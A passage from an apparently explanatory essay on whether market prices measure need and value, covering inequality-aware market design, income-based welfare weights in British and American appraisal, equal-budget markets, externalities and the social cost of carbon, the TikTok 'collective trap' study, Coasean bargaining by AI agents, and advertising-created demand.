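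An AI system would have to check this test's assumptions. The test treats all variation in willingness to pay among people with the same income as differences in need, but some of it comes from ignorance or habit. It also assumes that need is unrelated to income, but illness, for example, is more common among the poor. If poorer people need a good more but still buy less of it, the uncorrected test makes the market look better than it is.

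Weitzman acknowledged leaving out two large matters. One is what happens to the revenue, which Weitzman warned might be the most relevant consideration of all. Buyers in the example pay an average of $30 each. In the unequal society, a poor person with low need spends $16.80 and would get $30 back if the government shared the revenue equally. In another version of the same market, an oil company's owners might keep all of it.

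The model also leaves out what people would choose for themselves. A poor person with a ration of 10 units might rather have 6 units and some cash. If people could sell their ration tickets, buyer and seller would both be better off in their own judgment, but more of the good would end up with the rich. Weitzman accepted that overriding these preferences violates consumer sovereignty, the principle that people are the judges of their own good. He defended doing so only for things that society wants to distribute by need as an end in itself, such as medical care, basic food and legal aid, and conceded that deciding which things qualify is always somewhat arbitrary.

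### When selling below the market price helps

Later economists brought money back into the analysis. They looked for the best rules a planner could write without knowing who is needy, rather than choosing between one price and one ration as Weitzman had. This field is called inequality-aware market design.

In *Redistribution Through Markets* (2021), Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour studied a market in which buyers and sellers privately know how much they value an object and how much a dollar matters to them. When one side of the market is poorer than the other, the best design resembles a tax. Suppose poor farmers sell to richer city buyers. The planner could charge buyers $6, pay sellers $4, and share the remaining $2 from each sale among all the farmers. This prevents a few worthwhile sales but moves money to people for whom it matters more. When inequality within one side is large enough,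 and behavior in the market reveals it, price controls can be best even though they leave some people without the good.

A price control can help because buyers sort themselves by how much they would pay. Suppose a planner offers tickets at $9, and also offers a half chance of getting one for $2, paid only if the buyer wins. Someone who would pay up to $20 gains $11 from the sure ticket and $9 on average from the lottery, so they pay full price. Someone who would pay up to $10 gains $1 from the sure ticket and $4 on average from the lottery, so they choose the lottery. The planner doesn't have to ask about income, and no one gains by choosing the option meant for someone else. But if the lottery mostly attracts people who don't care for the event, most of the subsidy goes to them rather than to poorer people who want to attend.

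Akbarpour, Dworczak and Kominers (2023), in *Redistributive Allocation Mechanisms*, set out when such schemes are worth the waste. Their planner sees each person's label, such as having an income below some threshold, and can learn willingness to pay. What the planner can't see is a person's welfare weight, the social value of giving that person one more dollar. Two situations justify selling below the market price:

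- The label picks out a group that needs money more than whatever else the revenue would fund, everyone in the group wants the good, and the planner can't simply give the group cash. Then at least the lowest quality of the good should be free to those with the lowest willingness to pay. Basic housing may fit.
- Within a group, a low bid is strong evidence of hardship. This is likeliest when the planner can't observe incomes, the good is expensive, and tastes for it don't vary much.

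A market can produce more total benefit than a lottery even when it gives the good to the person who needs it less, provided the proceeds are shared. Suppose there is one unit for every two people, one rich and one poor. The rich person would pay $10 and values an extra dollar at *λ* = 0.5, while the poor person would pay $6 and has *λ* = 2. The unit is therefore worth 5 to the rich person and 12 to the poor one, so a free lottery produces an average total benefit of 8.5. If the planner instead sells the unit for just over $6, the rich person buys it and gains about $4, worth 2. That is the total benefit if the $6 leaves the community. If the planner splits the $6 equally between the two, the extra $3 is worth 1.5 to the rich person and 6 to the poor one, which raises the total to 9.5.

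Akbarpour and colleagues find that ordinary market prices are best in many and perhaps most settings, even for a planner who cares a lot about inequality. A city selling advertising space to corporations should take the highest bid and spend the money well. Ordinary prices also suit cheap everyday goods, since a person who won't pay $4 for olives probably doesn't like them.

The same reasoning applies to a price setter that knows a lot about its customers. In *Redistribution Through Market Segmentation*, Augias, Ghersengorin and Barreto (2026) consider a monopolist that charges different prices to different groups, and ask which grouping is best for poorer buyers. Suppose six people want a product that costs nothing to make. Two would pay up to $1, two up to $2 and two up to $3. One grouping puts both $1 buyers with one $2 buyer and one $3 buyer. The seller charges this group $1, since no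 other price would earn it more, and charges the remaining two people $2. Everyone buys, and the buyers gain $4 in total, $3 of which goes to the $3 buyers. Another grouping puts both $1 buyers with both $2 buyers. The seller again charges the mixed group $1, and it charges the $3 buyers $3. The buyers' total gain falls to $2, but all of it goes to the $2 buyers, and the seller earns $10 instead of $8.

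If willingness to pay mostly reflects income, the second grouping may well be better, but anyone who judged it by consumers' total dollar gains would reject it. Augias and colleagues cite a field experiment by Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra in which personalized prices reduced consumers' total gains but could still raise consumer welfare on measures that give extra weight to buyers who gain little. But a seller groups buyers for profit, so a regulator can't count on it to choose a helpful grouping.

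### Putting a number on the difference

A system that can't observe *λ* can estimate it from income. The usual method assumes that *λ* falls by the same proportion each time income doubles. That leads to a welfare weight, by which an analyst multiplies a person's gains and losses in money before adding them to other people's:

weight = (reference income ÷ person's income)^*η*.

The reference income is usually the national median. The exponent *η* is the elasticity of the marginal utility of income, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. At *η* = 0 a dollar counts the same for everyone, and at *η* = 1 it counts half as much for someone with twice the income.

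Suppose *η* is 1.3, the $4 buyer has half the median income, and the $6 buyer has twice the median. The weights are 2^1.3 = 2.46 and 2^−1.3 = 0.41, so the weighted bids are $9.85 and $2.44, and the $4 buyer now ranks higher. In *Distributional weighting and welfare/equity tradeoffs*, Acland and Greenberg call weights of this kind utility-weights, because they correct a bias in willingness to pay. One can accept that correction without also believing that a gain in well-being matters more when it goes to someone badly off.

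Governments use such weights to judge public projects. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British finance ministry's guidance on that work, starts from market prices to measure costs and benefits. Where markets fail, it corrects those prices to reflect a good's worth to society (economists call the result a shadow price). For projects with large effects on who gets what, analysts may apply the formula above with *η* = 1.3. They first adjust household incomes for size, since a family of four lives less well than a single person on the same income. They must show the weighted result beside the unweighted one so that decision-makers can see the weights' effect.

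The value of *η* can determine whether a scheme passes. For example, a scheme might give £1 million of benefits to people on half the median income and impose £5 million of costs on people on twice the median. Unweighted, it loses £4 million. With *η* = 1, the gain counts as £2 million and the cost as £2.5 million, so it still loses. With *η* = 1.3, the gain counts as £2.46 million and the cost as £2.03 million, so it passes. The scheme breaks even at an *η* of about 1.16.

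That is within the range of respectable estimates. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* on discounting lists 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5. The 1.3 comes from Richard Layard, Guy Mayraz and Stephen Nickell, who in 2008 compared people's incomes with how happy they said they were in surveys. The comparison depends on a 7 out of 10 meaning much the same to a rich person as to a poor one. Britain has also used two values at once, 1.3 for comparing rich and poor people today and 1.0 for comparing people today with future generations, who will presumably be richer. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report for the Treasury, recommended 1.25 for both and gave a plausible range of 1 to 1.5.

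The United States briefly allowed federal agencies to use income weights when assessing regulations. In November 2023, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees these assessments, revised its main guidance, Circular A-4, to let agencies weight costs and benefits by income, with *η* = 1.4. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) describes the weights as a new option alongside older ways of reporting who gains and who loses. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the revised circular took effect for proposed rules in March 2024. The office rescinded it on February 12, 2025, and reinstated the 2003 version. That April, Vought (2025), in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, also rescinded the companion guidance on federal spending and restored its 1992 version. By mid-2026, the office had issued no memorandum bringing the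 weights back.

| *η* | Weight at half the median income | Weight at twice the median income | Who uses or proposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 0.50 | Britain, for discounting future benefits |
| 1.25 | 2.38 | 0.42 | Freeman and Groom's recommendation |
| 1.3 | 2.46 | 0.41 | Britain, for welfare weights in the 2026 Green Book |
| 1.4 | 2.64 | 0.38 | United States, from 2023 to 2025 |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | 0.35 | Top of Freeman and Groom's range |

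The American weights had critics well before the change of government. One of the nine experts who reviewed the draft wrote in *What OIRA peer reviewers advised regarding notable proposed updates to Circular A-4* (2025) that most of them thought the changes on distribution were ill-advised. *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function* argues that weighting could be very inefficient for property losses and unfair for risks to life. American agencies normally value everyone's safety equally. Suppose an agency instead used each group's own willingness to pay for safety, and then applied weights with *η* = 1.4. If willingness to pay rises in proportion to income, the weights would overcorrect for wealth, and saving someone with twice the median income would count for about 24 percent less than saving someone on the median.

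Using weights also requires knowing who ultimately benefits. *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026), a study for Britain's Department for Transport, considers how benefits pass from one market into another. If a new bus line raises rents in a poor district, landlords receive some of the gain that an analyst has credited to tenants at a weight of 2.46. Income is also a rough guide to *λ*, since a dollar matters more to someone with heavy medical bills than to a healthy neighbor on the same salary.

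### Leaving redistribution to taxes

The scheme that costs the rich £5 million to give the poor £1 million passes the British test at *η* = 1.3, but many economists would still reject it because the government could instead tax the rich £5 million and give the money to the poor. Even if half of it were lost to administrative costs and people working less, the poor would get £2.5 million instead of £1 million.

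The legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell made the general form of this argument in 1994. They argued that redistributing through rules and projects discourages work just as an income tax does, because anyone who earns more loses some of the benefits. A rule that favors the poor also distorts whatever it regulates. A government could therefore replace it with the efficient rule, adjust the income tax so that no income group ends up worse off than before, and have money left over. On this view, analysts should add up unweighted dollars and leave inequality to the tax system.

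Nathaniel Hendren, an economist who studies taxation, accepted the logic but accounted for the cost of taxing. Getting a dollar to the poor through taxes costs more than a dollar, because higher rates lead people to earn or report less. A project that delivers a dollar to them directly avoids the extra cost, so even someone who cares only about efficiency should give its benefits more weight. Using American tax data, Hendren estimated that benefits to the poor should get roughly one and a half to two times the weight of benefits to the rich. The Green Book's formula gives people on half the median income about six times the weight of people on twice the median. With a ratio of two, the £1 million scheme fails badly. However, Hendren's weights measure the cost of redistributing under the existing tax system, not need. They match society's view of need only if the tax system already reflects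 that view.

Weitzman had answered the tax argument in advance by pointing out that the compensation it relies on is "practically never paid". Neither a city housing office nor an AI system that hands out appointments can change the income tax. If they ignore inequality because they expect someone else to deal with it, and nobody does, the poor lose out.

There is also a reply that holds even if the government does set taxes well. The tax argument rests on a theorem that Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz published in 1976, in which people differ only in their ability to earn. Doligalski, Dworczak and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design*, extended it to people who also differ in what they like or need. They found that the income tax is enough on its own if, besides the theorem's standard assumption about how preferences for work and goods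 combine, three conditions hold:

1. Differences in tastes don't change how much an extra dollar matters to people.
2. Society cares about differences in earning ability, but not about differences in taste.
3. Tastes and earning ability are unrelated, so that what people buy reveals nothing about what they can earn.

If any one of these fails, the government can do better by also intervening in the market for goods. For example, some people buy a lot of health care because they are ill, whereas in the Atkinson–Stiglitz theorem anyone who buys a lot must be rich, so the government may as well tax income. Someone who is both poor and ill has to cut back on everything else to pay for treatment, so an extra dollar matters more to them than to a healthy person on the same income. An income tax treats these two people the same, but the government can distinguish them by their purchases. Doligalski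 and colleagues show that the best policy in such a case combines a redistributive income tax with a subsidy for the first units of care and a tax on large amounts, which only people with earnings can afford.

Their model, in which people either can earn or can't, doesn't settle how often the conditions fail by enough to matter, which is an empirical question. The tax argument looks right for olives but weak for health care and housing. Even where it is right, it concerns what a government should do, not what a bid measures. An allocating system might have good reason to sell to the highest bidder and leave inequality to be addressed through taxes, but it would still be wrong to record that the highest bidder needed the good most.

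### Markets with equal budgets

If unequal wealth makes prices poor evidence of need, one remedy is to run a market with a different kind of money. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined shipwreck survivors who divide up an island by auction, bidding with equal numbers of clamshells. Nobody can envy what another person ends up with, because anyone could have bought the same things with their own shells. Organizations have since run real markets on this principle.

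Feeding America, a network of about 200 food banks, distributes truckloads of food that companies donate. Until 2005, it offered each new load to the food bank at the front of a waiting list, and counted a pound of potato chips the same as a pound of cereal. Headquarters didn't know what each food bank already had, so it might offer potatoes to a food bank in Idaho, which grows more of them than any other state.

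A group that included economists from the University of Chicago replaced the list with an auction. Each food bank receives an allowance of a currency called shares and submits sealed bids for the loads it wants. The allowance is larger where there are more poor people to feed, and spent shares go back to all the food banks by the same formula. Bids can be negative, so a food bank can earn shares by taking a load that nobody wants. Prices varied enormously. Cereal and pasta were expensive, while fresh produce cost almost nothing because it spoils and many food banks could get it locally.

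Canice Prendergast, one of the Chicago economists, later estimated that the reallocation raised the value of the food by 21 percent, or about $115 million a year. Small food banks got 72 percent more pounds per client than large ones, with little loss in nutrition. A high bid shows only that a food bank wants this load more than the other loads it could have had. It can't reflect a rich donor, because no food bank can buy shares with dollars.

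Universities face a similar problem with places in popular courses, which they would rather not sell. At the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, students describe how much they value each course, and a computer looks for prices in tokens at which everyone can have the best schedule they can afford. Exactly equal budgets don't quite work, because if two students want the last place in a seminar above all else, both can pay any price that either can. Eric Budish, who devised the method, solved this by making budgets slightly unequal at random and allowing small errors in the number of places filled. In an experiment with Wharton students, Budish and Judd Kessler found less envy than under the school's earlier auction, though students often made mistakes in describing what they wanted.

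Equal budgets remove the effect of wealth on bids, but they don't make bids a measure of need. The formula *w* ≈ *u* / *λ* still applies, with *λ* now meaning the value of one more token. A student who cares about only one course can bid every token on it, while a student who badly needs four has to split the same number of tokens among them. The second student bids less for each course, but may need each one more than the first student needs theirs. Feeding America deals with this by giving more shares to food banks that serve more poor people, but that requires a measure of need from outside the market.

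*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, suggests running markets of this kind among AI agents. People's agents would start with equal budgets of a virtual currency and bid in auctions. In one example, two assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation on the same dates for different users. One user cares most about being near the beach and the other about public transport. Each assistant bids according to how much the request matters to its user, and the one that gives way receives currency to spend on something its user cares about more. People rarely hold auctions over such small conflicts because the haggling isn't worth their time, but software could hold thousands a day.

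A bid in such a market would be better evidence of what a user wants than a bid in dollars, provided that the budgets have equal buying power. Tomašev and colleagues point to early studies in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users, so a person with a better agent would get more out of the same budget. Users would also have to remain the owners of the budgets, which would change if agents could earn and spend for themselves. The virtual currency also has to be exchanged for ordinary money at some point, since the accommodation's owner wants to be paid in dollars. The paper argues for rules on exchange between the two currencies, mainly to keep a crash among the agents from spreading and to protect the agent currency's purpose. Fairness is another reason for such rules, because if users could top up their agents' budgets with dollars, the rich would buy more currency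 and bids would again depend on wealth.

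## Which wants never reach a price?

Equal budgets would change how much each bidder counts, but prices would still reflect only the wants of people who buy and sell in the market. Suppose a good sells for $100, one more unit costs $100 to make, and each unit does $30 of harm to outsiders. The last buyer values a unit at about $100, so after subtracting the harm, that unit is worth about $70 to society, less than the $100 of labor and materials used to make it. An AI system that took the price as the value of one more unit to society would overstate that value by $30.

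The standard remedy is a tax equal to the harm, called a Pigouvian tax. Suppose each unit of a good does $30 of harm, 100 units sell at $100, and every extra dollar on the price drives away one buyer. A $30 tax raises the price to $130 and cuts sales to 70. The 30 buyers who drop out valued the good at between $100 and $130, less than the $130 that each unit costs society, harm included. The shortfall averages $15, so the tax saves $450. The remaining 70 units still do $2,100 of harm, but their buyers value them at more than their full cost. Buyers cut back by the same amount whether the government gives the $2,100 it collects to the people harmed or spends it on roads.

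Anyone correcting a price for harm has to know whether the price already includes a tax on that harm. If a unit costs $100 to make, causes $30 of harm and carries a $30 tax, the last buyer pays $130. Subtracting the harm from that price leaves $100, the cost of making the unit. A system that subtracted $30 from the $100 the seller keeps would count the harm twice.

Prices can also be too low. A flu shot may be worth $25 to the person who gets it and another $15 to people who would otherwise have caught the flu from them, but the patient's willingness to pay reflects only the $25.

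### Public goods and missing markets

Some things people want have no market price to correct. A flood wall, for example, protects every house in a valley, whether or not its owner helped pay. Economists call this a public good because one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to exclude anyone. Suppose ten households would each pay up to $50 for a wall that costs $300. Together they value it at $500, but no household would build it alone, and each does best if the others pay. If they all wait, an observer sees no sales and might conclude that nobody wants a wall.

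Everyone in a valley uses its flood wall, so what matters is the sum of their bids, not the highest bid as it would be for an umbrella that only one person can use. Finding a way to charge for a shared good solves only half the problem. A company could sell flood warnings for $5 a month, but it would then turn away a household that would pay $3, even though one more subscriber costs the company nothing.

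A market is missing when people would gain from trading something but have no way to do it. Nobody owns the air, so nobody can sell cleaner air. The same is true of safety from a risk that an AI firm imposes on everyone. Other markets are missing because one side knows more than the other. If an insurer sold insurance against quitting a job, most of its buyers would be people who were about to quit.

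### Air pollution and carbon

In a 2011 study, Nicholas Muller, Robert Mendelsohn and William Nordhaus measured how much harm from air pollution American prices left out. They estimated the damage from one more ton of each pollutant at each source, using a model of how pollution spreads and research on its health effects. They then multiplied that damage by the tons emitted and compared the result with each industry's value added, which is its sales minus what it buys from other firms.

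Pollution damage exceeded value added in six industries. The American Economic Association's *Environmental Accounting for Pollution in the United States Economy*, a summary of the study, lists them as solid waste combustion, sewage treatment, stone quarrying, marinas, oil-fired power plants, and coal-fired power plants. Damage from coal power was 0.8 to 5.6 times its value added, depending on assumptions about health and the cost of carbon. Damage was 34 percent of value added across all utilities and 38 percent in agriculture.

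Value added is calculated from market prices, which miss most of the benefit of treating sewage, just as they missed $9 of the benefit in the five-buyer market. The figures therefore don't show that the country should close its sewage plants. As the American Economic Association explains, they mean that these industries pollute more than they would if they had to pay for the damage. In most cases, the industries would then produce less and charge more.

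The gap also changes over time. Muller estimated in *Longrun Environmental Accounting in the US Economy* that air pollution damage fell from about 30 percent of American output after the Second World War to under 10 percent in 2016. Output grew faster than output minus damage before the Clean Air Act of 1970 and more slowly afterwards, so market figures first overstated progress and then understated it.

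Carbon dioxide is harder to value, because the damage from one ton spreads over the whole world and lasts for centuries. The social cost of carbon is the total of that damage, converted to today's money. In *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon*, Moore, Drupp and colleagues (2024) collected 1,823 estimates from 147 studies. The median was $39 a ton, but a few very large estimates raised the mean to $132. They also surveyed the researchers behind these studies, who thought the published figures were too low. Reweighting the estimates to match the methods those researchers preferred raised the mean to $283, with a range from $32 to $874.

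A larger collection, Tol's (2024) *Database for the meta-analysis of the social cost of carbon (v2026.1)*, gives a similar average. Its 14,884 estimates from 528 papers have a mean of about $112 per ton of carbon dioxide. (The database gives costs per ton of carbon, which makes every figure 3.67 times as large.) At the high end, Bilal and Känzig's (2024) *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* puts the cost above $1,200 per ton of carbon dioxide.

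Most of the disagreement is about a few choices:

- **How to discount the future.** At 2 percent a year, $1,000 of damage a century from now counts as $138 today. At 3 percent it counts as $52, and at 5 percent as less than $8. Moore and colleagues found that discounting explains 25 percent of the variation they could account for, more than anything else.
- **What warming does to the economy.** A hot year might cost a country some output once, or might slow its growth and leave it poorer in every later year. Treating damage as lasting raises the estimate by roughly half. Bilal and Känzig got their high figure by studying swings in global temperature, which track extreme weather more closely than the national temperatures that others had used.
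- **Whose losses count, and how much.** Welfare weights like those in the Green Book more than double the average estimate, because warming hits poor people hardest. An encyclopedia article, *Social cost of carbon*, gives official American values of $51 a ton under President Obama, $1 to $7 under President Trump, whose officials focused on damage inside the United States, and more than $190 under President Biden.

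In 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped assigning any value to the cost of carbon emissions when it repealed greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. According to Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, the agency argued that the repeal would change global temperature by less than the uncertainty in the estimates. Leaving a cost out has the same effect as setting it to zero, and only 1.1 percent of the estimates in Tol's database are below zero. An AI system that ignored carbon because economists disagree about its cost would therefore be using a figure that almost none of them defend.

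### People and animals who cannot bid

Much of the damage from carbon emissions will fall on people who haven't been born yet. Burke, Zahid and colleagues (2026) estimated that someone who took one long-haul flight a year over the past decade will have caused about $25,000 of damage by 2100 (range $6,000 to $77,000). The fares reflected the traveler's demand and the airline's costs, but not what people in 2090 would have paid to prevent the flights.

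Today's prices do reflect some future wants. A forest owner who expects timber to be scarce in 30 years can leave the trees standing and sell the land to someone who will wait. This works for things that somebody can own and store, but less well for wants further in the future. An investor who needs a 5 percent return will pay less than $8 today for timber that will sell for $1,000 in a century, however badly people may need it then.

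Animals never bid, so their wants affect prices only through people who care about them. If a carton of eggs from caged hens costs $3 and a carton from free-range hens costs $5, shoppers who buy the free-range eggs show that they would pay at least $2 extra for what they believe about the hens. Finding out how much better the hens' lives are would require studying the hens. If shoppers stopped caring, the premium would vanish and the hens would suffer as much as before.

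### Paying to stay on TikTok, and paying to be rid of it

Prices can fail to reflect even a willing buyer's wants. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested this in 2023 with more than 1,000 American college students (*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, 2024). Their main samples included 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users.

The researchers first asked each student how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else stayed. Students answered a series of yes-or-no offers that narrowed the lowest amount they would accept to a $20 range. A computer would later draw an offer at random, and a student could receive it only if their answers showed they would accept it, so nobody gained by exaggerating. The researchers then asked the same question but told students to suppose that all the other participants at their university had also been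 offered money to leave. Finally, they let students choose for everyone, asking whether they would pay to have all participating students deactivate, themselves included, or would have to be paid to accept it.

| Average for current users, four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed if others have been asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
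| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |

By the usual measure, TikTok was worth $55 a month to its average user, yet the same user would have paid $24 to remove it from campus. These answers are consistent because the first compares using TikTok with quitting alone, while the second compares it with a campus where nobody uses it. Relative to a campus without the platform, if using it while others do is worth *a*, and staying off while others use it is worth *b*, then a student would need a payment of at least *a* − *b* to quit alone. The average user's answers imply that *a* = −$24 and *a* − *b* = $55, so *b* = −$79. The average user is therefore worse off with TikTok on campus, but would be much worse off as the only person not using it. For Instagram, *a* is −$6 and *b* is −$53.

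Even a student with perfect self-control could be in this position. In *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), the most common reason people gave for using platforms they wanted gone was fear of missing out, which 40 percent of these TikTok users and 76 percent of these Instagram users named as their main motive. Students who didn't use the platforms would pay even more to have others leave, an average of $65 for TikTok and $39 for Instagram, though the Instagram figure comes from only 25 people.

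The averages don't show how users split. Sixty percent of TikTok users would pay for everyone to leave the platform, but only 46 percent of Instagram users would, and the median Instagram user would have needed about $10 to accept everyone leaving. The TikTok result also looks weaker in a plain survey question, where only 33 percent of TikTok users said they would rather live in a world without TikTok, while 57 percent of Instagram users said the same about Instagram.

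The sample could have overrepresented people who dislike social media, since only 57 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users agreed to take part. But 39 percent of the Instagram users who refused also preferred a world without it. The mass deactivation never happened, because it required recruiting two-thirds of the students at a university. Participants in the Instagram study put the chance of reaching that share at 45 percent on average, and those who thought it more likely did not value the platform more. The method might also make any product look bad, so Bursztyn and colleagues tried it on map apps too. Map users would have needed a substantial payment to accept everyone giving up the apps.

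A buying agent that kept its user's TikTok account open would be serving that student correctly, but an allocating system that took the $55 as a reason to give the campus more TikTok would make the average student worse off. Sellers gain by making *b* worse. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of Apple's iPhones, which show messages from Android phones in green bubbles rather than blue, so that everyone in a chat can see who lacks an iPhone.

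### Estimating prices that don't exist

Economists have two main ways to put a price on something that nobody sells. One is the hedonic method, which infers the price from differences in the price of something else. Suppose two similar houses sell for $400,000 and $385,000, and the air outside the second has 5 more micrograms of soot per cubic meter. Buyers seem to pay $3,000 to avoid each microgram. With thousands of sales, an analyst can estimate the effect of soot while holding size, age and distance from the city center constant.

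Streets with clean air also tend to have better schools and less noise, and an analyst who can't measure these will attribute their value to the air. Kenneth Chay and Michael Greenstone avoided this problem in 2005 by comparing American counties that federal law had forced to clean up in the 1970s with counties that it had not. They found that a 1 percent fall in soot and dust raised house prices by 0.2 to 0.35 percent, whereas ordinary comparisons had given erratic answers. Other errors make the estimate too low. Buyers can't pay to avoid pollution they don't know about, and poor families bid little for clean air because they have little money. Applied to wages, the method values risks to life by the extra pay for dangerous jobs, so it has the same problem as Kader Mia's day's work.

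House prices also can't show what people would pay to protect a place they will never visit, so economists use surveys. After the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spilled oil along the Alaskan coast in 1989, Richard Carson and colleagues described a program to prevent another such spill and asked Americans whether they would vote for it if it cost them a given amount in tax. The median household would pay about $31, or $2.8 billion across the country.

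People answering a survey don't have to hand over the money, so they often name more than they would pay. They may also be expressing general approval of the cause. In a survey from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to stop migrating birds from dying in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Asking people to vote yes or no on a specific tax that they believe might pass reduces both problems but doesn't remove them.

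Since the two methods have different errors, agreement between them is stronger evidence than a precise estimate from either one. An AI system could run both at a scale no research team could afford, but a million more house sales won't reveal differences in school quality that nobody recorded, and people interviewed by a chatbot still don't have to pay what they say they would.

### Can the people affected simply bargain?

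The economist Ronald Coase replied differently in 1960, arguing that the people affected will set the missing price themselves if they can bargain. Suppose a factory's smoke does $50,000 of damage a year to a laundry next door, and a filter would cost $30,000. If the laundry has a legal right to clean air, the factory buys the filter because that is cheaper than compensating the laundry. If the factory has a right to make smoke, the laundry pays it between $30,000 and $50,000 to install one. The factory installs the filter either way, and the law determines only who pays. If the filter cost $60,000, the factory would not install it under either rule, and should not, because the filter would cost more than the damage it prevents.

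Coase knew that bargaining is rarely so easy. In the example of the $100 good, the corrective tax saved $450. If the harm falls on 300 neighbors, an equally good bargain would gain each of them at most a few dollars, which is less than the value of the time they would spend reading the first letter about it.

AI agents could lower the costs that keep the 300 neighbors from acting. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low cost, though they build on an earlier essay by Coase about why firms exist and don't discuss bargaining over pollution. An agent could find everyone downwind, ask each of them how much the smoke matters, and hold 300 negotiations at once. At 5 cents a household, this would cost $15.

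A small market of this kind has already appeared. Shahidi and colleagues describe a service from Cloudflare, which manages traffic for websites, that lets site owners charge AI agents for crawling their pages. Previously, owners bore the cost of these visits and had no practical way to bill for them. This case is unusually easy, though, because the owner is present, knows who is visiting and can block them.

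Elsewhere, several obstacles remain even when negotiating is easy. One is that people have to know who holds a right before they can trade it. Website owners and AI companies are in court over whether the companies may use the sites' content at all, and each side thinks the other is wronging it. Drafting agreements faster doesn't settle that dispute, and people have more reason to fight over a right when it becomes easier to sell.

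Holdouts can also keep wants from reaching a price. If the factory needs consent from all 300 neighbors, the last to sign can demand most of the gain, so everyone wants to be last. Disney avoided this by buying the land for Walt Disney World anonymously. Agents could buy anonymously for smaller buyers, but the identity checks that Shahidi and colleagues think agent markets will need against fraud would make this harder. They also note that people settle partly because their time is valuable. An agent loses little by waiting, which might make holdouts worse.

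The holdout problem has a mathematical basis. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if a buyer and a seller each know only their own price limit, and may or may not have anything to gain from trading, no voluntary arrangement without outside money can guarantee that they trade whenever both would benefit. Each has a reason to bluff, so some beneficial trades don't happen. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that in large groups where anyone can refuse to take part, the chance that a worthwhile public project goes ahead can shrink toward zero. Both results hold even if communication is effortless. AI agents might avoid the problem if each could prove that it was reporting its user's true limit, but a user who knew this could lie to the agent.

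Agents acting for the TikTok users could privately find the students who wanted to leave and draft a pact that took effect only once enough had signed. But even with others leaving, the average user would still want to be paid $39 to leave, so many would be tempted to sign and then secretly return, and someone would have to enforce the pact. The 40 percent of users who would not pay for everyone to leave would have to be paid to leave or allowed to stay.

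Unequal budgets undermine Coase's claim that the outcome doesn't depend on who holds the right. A poor family might refuse $2,000 to put up with a year of smoke from a factory, yet be able to offer only $300 to stop it. Even if negotiating is free, the factory will install a $1,000 filter if the family has the right to clean air, but not if the factory has the right to pollute.

Some of those affected by economic decisions, such as hens and the people of 2150, cannot instruct an agent to bid for them. A government could appoint one and give it a budget. But people alive today would decide how large the budget was and what the agent should bid for, so its bids would reflect how much they thought they owed to hens or future people.

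## When is demand made by the seller?

Market prices leave out the wants of hens and future people, but they can include wants created by advertising. If an advertisement persuades someone to pay $80 for a watch that they wouldn't have bought for $40 the day before, the sale looks like any other in the records. Anyone who reads those records has to decide whether the sale is evidence of what the buyer wants or only of the seller's ability to persuade.

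### Galbraith's demons and Hayek's novels

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith thought that sellers created much of the demand in rich countries. In "The Dependence Effect", a chapter of *The Affluent Society* (1958), he imagined a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware or orange squash. We would applaud any effort to find him the goods. But if he had cultivated the demons himself, and every effort to calm them stirred them up further, he might wonder whether he needed more goods or fewer demons. Lipton's *The Mythology of Affluence* quotes the principle behind the story, that a person's wants "cannot be urgent if they must be contrived for him". On this view, a high price for silk shirts may show only that sellers have stirred up a desire for them.

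Friedrich Hayek replied in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961). He agreed that production creates wants, but denied that this makes them unimportant. He thought the only innate wants are probably for food, shelter and sex, and that people learn the rest by seeing others enjoy things. Nobody wanted novels before they existed, so if wants created by production were worthless, literature would be worthless too, and so would schools' efforts to give children a taste for it.

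Hayek also thought it obvious that no producer can deliberately determine what consumers want. In his view, each producer is only one influence among many, competing with rival sellers and the example of neighbors. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have "some validity" if a producer did have that power.

Hayek was right that the origin of a want doesn't determine its worth. But given his concession, the rest of the dispute depends on how much power a particular seller has over a particular buyer, and that may have changed since 1961.

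Both arguments leave room for a distinction based on how the influence works. A teacher can tell her pupils that she means to make them love poetry and her lessons will work just as well, but a shop's countdown timer won't hurry buyers who know that it restarts at zero. Manipulated demand is demand that exists because someone exploited a weakness in how buyers choose, and that buyers would disown if they saw how it arose. Sellers who inform buyers or cultivate their tastes don't create this kind of demand, even when the buyers would never have thought of the product on their own. Perfume advertising is a harder case, because people know that the scent won't make them look like the model and many buy it anyway. If they still enjoy wearing it knowing this, the definition doesn't count their demand as manipulated.

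### Judging a purchase after tastes have changed

Economists have mostly tried to judge advertising without sorting influences into good and bad, but they have still had to choose whether to use buyers' tastes from before or after the advertising. Suppose a watch costs $40 to make and $20 per buyer to advertise. Before seeing the advertisement, a buyer would pay at most $30 for the watch. Afterwards, they would pay up to $90, and they buy it for $80.

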